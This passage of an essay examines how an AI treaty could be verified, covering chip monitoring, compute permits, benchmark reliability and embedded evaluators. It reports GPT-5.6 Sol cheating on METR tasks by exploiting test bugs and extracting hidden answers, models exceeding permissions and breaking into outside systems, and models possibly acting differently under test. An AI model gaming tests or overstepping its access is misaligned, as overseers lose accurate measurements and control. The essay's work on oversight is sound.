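In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated how long each mechanism would take to prepare, assuming that governments badly wanted an agreement.

| Mechanism | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Registry of who owns AI chips and where | under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips and check their identity | under 1 year |
| Satellite images | under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates and perimeters | under 2 years |
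| Chips that reveal their location by answering signals from known servers | 2–4 years |
| Secure processor in a sealed box beside each chip | 1–2 years, plus about 1 to produce and install |
| AI chips with strong security built in | 3–5 years |

The mechanisms that are quickest to set up depend more on access than on new technology, and nuclear treaties already provide for inspectors and cameras. These mechanisms would locate the chips, while the slower ones are mostly for finding out what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They are probably right, though the hard part then falls to governments rather than engineers.

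One of their proposals would let inspectors limit what chips can do without having to read any code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. A group that writes 100,000 tokens of text a second for customers, at 4 bytes each, needs to send only 400 kilobytes a second. Groups training a large model together, though, have to keep exchanging their adjustments to its parameters. For a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, one exchange is 2 terabytes and would take 58 days at that speed. Even with the data compressed a thousandfold, an exchange would take 83 minutes, and 10,000 of them would take over a year and a half.

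The limit would also hinder some permitted uses, such as generating video, and new training methods might need far less communication. But inspectors could enforce it with specialised networking equipment, cameras and site visits, without new AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think it might be among the most effective options if governments needed one soon.

The estimates are in years of serious work, and less of that work has been done than the time elapsed suggests. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they list were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Grants for research on the sealed-box approach came to $4.1 million in 2024. The newsletter post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an early workshop on verifying AI treaties, which about 40 people attended. The field has since grown. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that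 over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss confidential computing, re-running of workloads, sensors and mathematical proofs. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described the engineers working on data-centre verification as a small group.

Some newer designs try to avoid relying on trust in the other side's chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps record evidence of what a cluster did. The developer keeps the evidence but commits to it in advance, so it cannot change the record later. The verifier then picks random samples, which the developer must feed into a secure computer that releases only an answer in an agreed format. The design relies on repeated computation and physical monitoring until cryptographic proofs become efficient enough to replace them. How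 well it would hold up against a government trying to cheat needs to be tested, as the accounts of these newer designs mostly cover plans and early engineering.

### A market in compute

Christoph's permits would go beyond thresholds by putting a price on compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute and other signs of capability, and cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers could trade their permits. The independent evaluations would determine a risk multiplier for the number of permits each run needs.

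Suppose a permit covers 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and costs $10 million. The 90-day run needs 27 permits, or $270 million. A multiplier of 0.5 for strong safeguards would reduce the developer's bill to $135 million, and a multiplier of 2 would raise it to $540 million. The $405 million difference would pay for a great deal of safety work, but it would also put great pressure on whoever sets the multiplier.

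Christoph would use random audits and escalating penalties to make evasion more expensive than compliance, instead of having regulators watch every run. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching a developer that hides the 90-day run, the fine must exceed $2.7 billion to outweigh the $270 million saved. He would spend part of the revenue from selling permits on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

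He lists several difficulties himself. Europe's carbon market began with too many permits, and their price crashed. A regulator might find it hard to say which runs are high-stakes, and the monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. Developers might also split training into smaller runs to stay under the threshold. Three runs of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, each continuing from where the last stopped, produce a model trained with 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, though no single run crosses 10<sup>26</sup>. A rule that counts all the compute used to train the final model would cover this case, but the regulator would need to know the model's training history.

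In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a similar market, but theirs is meant to reward developers for using less compute, which would save energy and help universities and small companies compete. Greater efficiency serves that purpose, just as burning less coal in a power station helps the climate, but it is a problem for Christoph's. A developer that finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with a third of the compute has to buy only a third of the permits.

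### How fast a threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding better ways to train models, so a FLOP yields more capability every year, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide will cause about as much warming in 2030 as it does now. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today will take 10<sup>26</sup>/9, or about 10<sup>25</sup>, in two years. If it improves sixfold a year, the model will take 10<sup>26</sup>/36, or just under 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

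| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The compute needed for a given level of performance is falling at an uncertain rate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated that for language models it had been halving about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Their data ended before developers began to get large gains from further training after the main run, so a sixfold reduction a year may not be an extreme case today. They measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed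 for dangerous skills may fall at a different rate. I would not assume that the rate is the same for hacking as for biology.

These rates determine how long monitors could detect the training of a model with a given capability. Within two years at the faster rate, matching today's 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model would take about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which 1,000 chips of the kind in the example could do in about three months at 35% utilisation. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, so it would no longer cover that training. At the threefold rate, the training would still need about 4,000 chips for three months.

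A permit market has the same problem. To keep threefold annual efficiency gains from raising the capability its permits allow, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. Europe's carbon cap currently falls by about 4% of a fixed baseline each year, and governments fought hard over that.

Lowering a legal compute threshold as training becomes more efficient would cover more and more small developers, including university groups. A fixed threshold also gradually stops singling out the leading developers, because the largest training runs have grown several-fold a year. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification cannot keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. They see its role as monitoring the newest models closely enough for governments to prepare defences before others catch up. Limits on chip production could give governments more time, but at a high cost.

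### Compute after training

A training figure also leaves out much of the compute that makes a model capable. After the main run, developers train a model further on examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. SB 53 counts this later training towards its threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended counting only the main run, which would give a lower figure for the same model. Emissions inventories differ in a similar way when they define managed land differently.

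Reinforcement learning is hard to inspect because much of its compute is used to generate attempts, and a chip generating attempts looks much like a chip answering customers. The limits on connections between groups of chips would hamper it less than they would hamper the main training run. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers. Training the small model may take very little compute, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count some of the large model's compute as well. Emissions accounting raises a similar question about who is responsible for the emissions from making imported steel.

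Running a finished model can take more compute than training it. If the developer in the example uses its 100,000 chips to run the model for the remaining 275 days of the year, at the same utilisation, they do 8.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, three times the training total. Some of that compute serves more customers, but spending more compute on each problem also lets a model solve harder ones. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws cover large developers instead of particular models. One reason they give is that capability and risk increasingly come from the software around a model and the compute used to run it, so rules based on training compute may soon be outdated.

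Scher and Thiergart build much of their report around limits on large training runs, but they say that a run's size is an imperfect proxy for its danger and will probably become a worse one. They use size because nobody knows how to define a dangerous run directly. Their mechanisms would still be useful for other rules, since a verifier that can tell what a cluster ran can also check whether the developer tested the right model.

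### The same figure from two developers

Suppose two developers each train a model with 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and inspectors confirm both figures. One tests its model for three months, finds that it will help users plan an attack on a power grid, and fixes the flaw before release. The other releases its model the day after training ends. Their compute reports are identical because they cover only the computation used in training, not the safety work done afterwards.

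Measuring compute can even put the careful developer at a disadvantage. If it fixes the flaw by retraining and uses another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, its total under SB 53 rises to 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so its model looks more dangerous than its rival's. In Christoph's market it would need three more permits. It would be no worse off than its rival only if its risk multiplier were at least a tenth lower, which depends on whether an evaluation can distinguish the two models.

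## Can evaluation results serve as the measure?

An evaluation could tell those two models apart. If testers asked each for help attacking a power grid, the repaired model would refuse and the other would help. But the testers would have to think of testing for power grid attacks, and the result would cover only that danger. An agreement would need scores that are comparable across developers and don't depend on who runs the test.

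### What a test result can show

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A behaviour test measures what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, for example whether it stays within the systems it has permission to use. A safeguard test measures how easily someone can get harmful help despite the model's training to refuse and the filters around it.

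A capability score tracks the hazard more closely than training compute does, but it is a poor measure of safety effort. Suppose one developer's model solves 70 of 100 hacking tasks and a rival's solves 7. The rival may have taken no precautions. If the first developer adds filters that block nine of every ten successful attempts, testers who leave the filters on will record 7 for both models. A third model that could solve 70 might also score 7 because the testers gave it no tools or cut off its answers too early.

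A weak model, a strong model behind a good safeguard, and a strong model that somebody tested badly can therefore all score 7. The safeguarded model is safe only while the safeguard works. If someone steals the model and runs it without the filters, it solves 70 tasks again.

Testers can tell a weak model from a safeguarded one by testing it with the safeguards off and then on. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without the usual restrictions. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also reports capabilities and safeguards separately. It found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, allowed help with cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. It also warned that anyone who downloads an open model like this one can get around its safeguards.

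The difference between the two runs, 63 tasks in the example, would be a bad measure of safety effort to reward. The rival with the weak model and no filters shows a difference of zero, although its model is the less dangerous of the two if the other developer's filters fail. A developer could also score well by making its model refuse every question about chemistry, including questions from students.

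Even a reliable capability score needs a limit to compare it with. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, received two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games that players have to work out without instructions. It measures general ability, not danger, but any test of what a model can do has the same problem.

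ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation behind the benchmark ran it with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed it:

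| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than at maximum effort without the adapter. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

ARC Prize considers both harnesses legitimate because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

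OpenAI had argued for the second approach a few weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on the same two features. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but its reasoning is sound because customers use its products with those features on.

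People who saw only the headline figures could easily compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra look nearly 13 times as good, but the ratio is 8 when both use the Standard harness.

Companies want high scores on benchmarks that help sell their models, but under an agreement they would want low scores on a test that triggers costly duties. A developer could lower its score by leaving off any of the settings that OpenAI turned on to raise one. With the Standard harness and low effort, a developer could truthfully report 17.5% for a model that is capable of 99.9%, almost six times as much. The default emission factors for Chinese coal were off by much less.

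### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how METR treated the model's cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test software and used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

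Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is under 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If the testers discard the four attempts in which it cheated, the model has solved three of six, and the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

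METR tried all three methods on Sol's real results:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon.

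The choice of rule also changes how companies rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would be nearly seven working weeks. If an agreement required extra precautions above 40 hours, Sol would not need them under METR's usual rule but would under either of the others. Even under the usual rule, the range is wide enough to cause many of the false alarms that make cooperation so difficult.

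Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do, but less sense for an agreement about danger. A model that breaks into the test software to find the answers has shown a worrying skill as well as bad behaviour, yet the rule lowers its score. Under such an agreement, it would be better to report cheating separately, although METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

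METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. This is a reasonable expert judgment, but rival governments would find it harder to accept than a number they could calculate themselves.

### A coding test with broken questions

Some tests give wrong results even when everyone runs them the same way. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it was abandoning a popular coding benchmark, partly because of contamination, which means that models have seen the test material in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which models add features to real software projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight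 months.

OpenAI then audited the replacement, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249. Some tasks rejected correct solutions for not matching details that the instructions never mentioned. Others left out requirements or misled the model, and some had such weak checks that incomplete work passed.

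If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Weak checks could account for some of these, since the engineers put 69 tasks (9.4%) mainly in that category, though the agents put only 30 (4.1%) there. The model probably also guessed what some of the faulty tests required, or knew the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another group, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

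A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This does not really contradict OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are solvable but have weak checks. Without those, OpenAI's two counts come to roughly 23% and 25%. Still, careful reviewers of the same tasks did not agree on how many were faulty.

If the faults affected all models equally, they would distort the scores but not the ranking, much as a constant error in an emissions inventory barely affects a percentage target. But contamination affects models differently, because it depends on what each developer trained on. Even equal faults would be a problem for an absolute threshold. If 30% of the tasks in a hacking test were impossible, a model that solved all the others would score 70%, so a threshold of 75% would never flag any model.

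Benchmarks also become outdated. A benchmark on which scores have risen from 23% to 80% in eight months will soon be unable to distinguish between the best models, so the parties to an agreement would have to keep adopting new tests and arguing about how to compare old scores with new ones.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Unlike the coding and game benchmarks, many benchmarks are meant to measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether these measure anything besides general ability. For each of dozens of language models, they combined results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score. This score explained about 71% of the variation in chat models' results on these tests.

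They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability score's ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
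| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

An ordinary capability test would correlate with the combined score at roughly 84%, the square root of 0.71. The first four benchmarks in the table have correlations about that high, so in practice they were capability tests. Training compute predicted their results about as well as the combined score did, and slightly better for three of the four. A developer could apparently have improved its score on ETHICS by training a larger model and doing no safety work, and an agreement that rewarded the score would have encouraged the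 race it was meant to restrain. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

The correlations do not prove that size alone raised the scores, because the companies with the most compute may also have spent the most on safety. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

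The models they tested are now old, but their distinction between knowing what is right and behaving well still holds. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the most capable models of its time and cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. OpenAI built a new test for its successor, Astra, that checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. As capability rose, behaviour got worse in one generation and, on this test, better in the next.

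A result of 0% is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Any developer that writes a test can also train the next model on similar tasks. A perfect result is also weaker evidence when it comes from few attempts. If a model never oversteps in 100 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30 breaches in every 1,000 such tasks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained more generally that what companies publish does too little to check whether results hold outside the test.

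### The car that recognised the laboratory

The car industry has had a measure that was accurate in the laboratory but not outside it. Regulators used to approve diesel cars by running them on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds and measuring the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. These gases harm the lungs and are easy to measure, so the test seemed a sound basis for comparing manufacturers.

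In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Two were Volkswagens that had stayed within the legal emissions limit in laboratory tests. On the road, one emitted about 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it in ordinary driving.

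Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software recognised the emissions test. The software looked for signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, as happens when a car is on rollers, and then turned the exhaust treatment fully on. In normal driving it turned the treatment down, which saved fuel and reduced wear. The company had put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide. The laboratory figures were accurate, but they did not show what these cars emitted on the road.

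The European Union was already preparing a road test, and from September 2017 new types of car had to pass it as well as the laboratory test. A driver takes the car on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, split between town, country and motorway, with the instruments on board. Traffic, hills and weather make each trip different, so software cannot easily recognise the test.

Road testing made the measurement less precise. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the road test at first allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168, to give manufacturers time to adapt. From 2020 it allowed new types 1.5 times as much, or 120, with the remaining margin covering measurement error in the portable instruments. A car that emitted 115 milligrams per kilometre would then pass on the road but fail in the laboratory. Regulators accepted the looser limit because the road test was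 much harder to cheat.

AI models can also behave differently when tested than they do in use. The closest equivalent of the road test would be for outsiders to test released models through ordinary customer accounts, with tasks that change each time and are unknown to the developer, and compare the results with the official ones. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody could say which result was right.

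AI testers face two difficulties that the car inspectors did not. Driving a car on an ordinary road does no special harm, but testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid to find out whether it would. The inspectors could also obtain the cars, whereas a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside can try it.

### Who publishes results

An agreement can only compare evaluation results that other parties can see. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, it found results that it could match to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. The results were available at or before launch for only nine of those models. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813.

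The firm set a fairly strict standard. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that a result had to include a figure or a substantive conclusion about something such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A company's statement that it had trained the model safely did not count, and neither did a result for a different size of the same model. Of the 857 releases, 741 were meant for products and 116 were research models.

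That method affects the percentages a lot. Suppose one company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes a thorough test of the largest, while another releases one model and publishes a brief test. The first company's disclosure rate is 10% and the second's is 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank companies by safety, because companies name and count their versions differently.

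Someone may also have run a test without publishing the result. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in which CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese government, found serious risks in Chinese models. Most of the results it reports are anonymous. A foreign government could tell from these that Chinese testers take some risks seriously, but not which developer had the problem or whether the developer fixed it.

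The Reuters report gives no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% is not evidence that Chinese companies publish less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a leading text model for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is narrower than the percentage but probably more useful, because it concerns the models most likely to be dangerous.

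Counting publications would be easy and would reward developers for being open, but it would also reward them for publishing many results about harmless models. And if developers were penalized for publishing bad results but not for publishing nothing, those with the worst results would keep quiet.

### Governments testing together

The nearest thing to a common method comes from government AI institutes that have tested models jointly. In the autumn of 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public benchmarks on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published what happened on two of them:

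| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In mathematics, the teams shared their code and records and found that their scores differed because of limits on answer length and how the software extracted the final answer. After they fixed this, the scores nearly agreed. In reading, the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The American team spent more time on its instructions and had the model reason step by step, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's.

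The margins of error are well under one point, so a reader who saw only the British and American reading scores would conclude that they came from different models. Such margins leave out the effect of the testers' choices, which here was more than ten times as large as the margins themselves.

These conditions were about as good as they could be. The teams met every week, they had no reason to deceive one another, and anyone could download the model. In 2025 the network ran further exercises, one on whether models follow safety rules in different languages and one on AI agents. The United States does not appear in the Australian Department of Industry's account of the language exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), or in UK AISI's list of participants in the agent exercise.

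In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guidance for testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers always to score answers with the same criteria and graders, but it is more flexible about the prompts and settings that produce the answers. If the purpose is to find out what a model can do, testers may have to adapt the prompts to each model, because a prompt that suits one may hide the abilities of another. The guidance advises them to document every change and its effect on the score.

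ARC Prize faced the same choice with its two harnesses, and under the guidance the choice depends on the purpose of the test. An agreement would have to make it in advance. For dangerous capabilities, it should probably use each model's best performance, since an attacker would also look for the prompts that work. But then the score depends partly on how hard the testers tried, and a government testing its own country's developers might not try very hard.

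The guidance covers only tests that software can grade, and mostly tests of capability. It leaves out safeguards, behaviour, agents and how to interpret results, so the shared method is so far most developed for the tests whose scores reveal least about effort. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members intend to give particular attention to agents next. It also describes the Canadian institute's argument for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method while holding back dangerous material and data that developers could train on, which would require rivals to accept results from questions they had not seen.

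The network's ten members include the United States and the European Union, but not China. Scher and Thiergart note that in testing between rival states, each side would need to know that the other had submitted the right model, and both would want to keep their secrets. They suggest running the test on chips with confidential computing and checking that the code and parameters tested match those in use. They expect basic versions of this to be possible soon, though perhaps not secure enough against a determined government. They also warn that the tests themselves may not establish many of the properties governments care about.

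Some comparisons would be reliable enough to use. If one institute tested every developer's model in the same month, with the same scoring and equal effort, a gap of 30 points would be hard to attribute to differences in testing. But the exercise with Llama suggests that if each government tested its own developers, a gap of 9 points could come from the prompts alone.

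## Can inspectors judge the safety work that no number captures?

Even a sound test score doesn't show whether a team rushed its checks before a launch, whether managers overruled a warning, or whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system. An inspector who spent months inside the company could judge all of these without measuring them in a common unit. Inspectors already make such judgments about restaurants, nuclear power stations and banks. This is difficult in an agreement because the other parties have to trust an opinion about evidence that most of them will never see.

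### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked every frontier developer to give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models behaved as intended, both during and after training. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to it whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

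Amodei took his precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes seat supervisors among the staff. But a bank supervisor works for the state, has a legal right to see the books and can order changes, whereas an embedded evaluator is there by invitation. Even supervisors with those powers can fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had.

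Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic puts the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years, and concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays for the work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

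A team from METR followed in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, conversations with lawyers or the design of the models, though Anthropic may share design details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions and can remove passages only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may tell the public if it finds the cuts excessive.

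OpenAI announced a narrower version on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, which is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

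Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with anyone the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

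For an agreement, what inspectors assess may matter more than the access they get. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four assessments but points out that none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei listed that task first when he described the job.

Preparing for an inspection can also uncover problems before the inspectors look at anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model got into real outside systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

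### Who decides what they publish

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on the 5th both companies were still seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by the 8th.

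Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information. A contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such terms are ordinary in the technology business, but they are more of a problem here because the facts that show how dangerous a model is would often also help a rival build one.

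More than a hundred researchers set out terms for evaluators working inside AI companies in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). A developer should not own its evaluator, do other significant business with it or tie its pay to its findings. The developer may redact only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators also need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues if their findings are unflattering. The signatories want several evaluator organisations inside each company, and want them to be free to explain where their conclusions differ.

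The case for such protection rests partly on the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident had influenced some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Inspectors who need to be invited back have a reason to be gentle, and readers cannot tell how much that affected this report.

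The researchers also had too much material to read, which limited the value of their access. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, as saying that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

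### An argument that a reviewer can take apart

Inspectors can start by asking the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A simple safety case for a model used inside the company might claim that the model lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe, that it would not try even if it had them, and that the company would stop it if it did try. Each claim needs its own evidence.

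Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims and lists limitations. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular way these models were trained, and tests of the models themselves. From each of these four, it concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the overall claim is stronger than any of the conclusions that support it.

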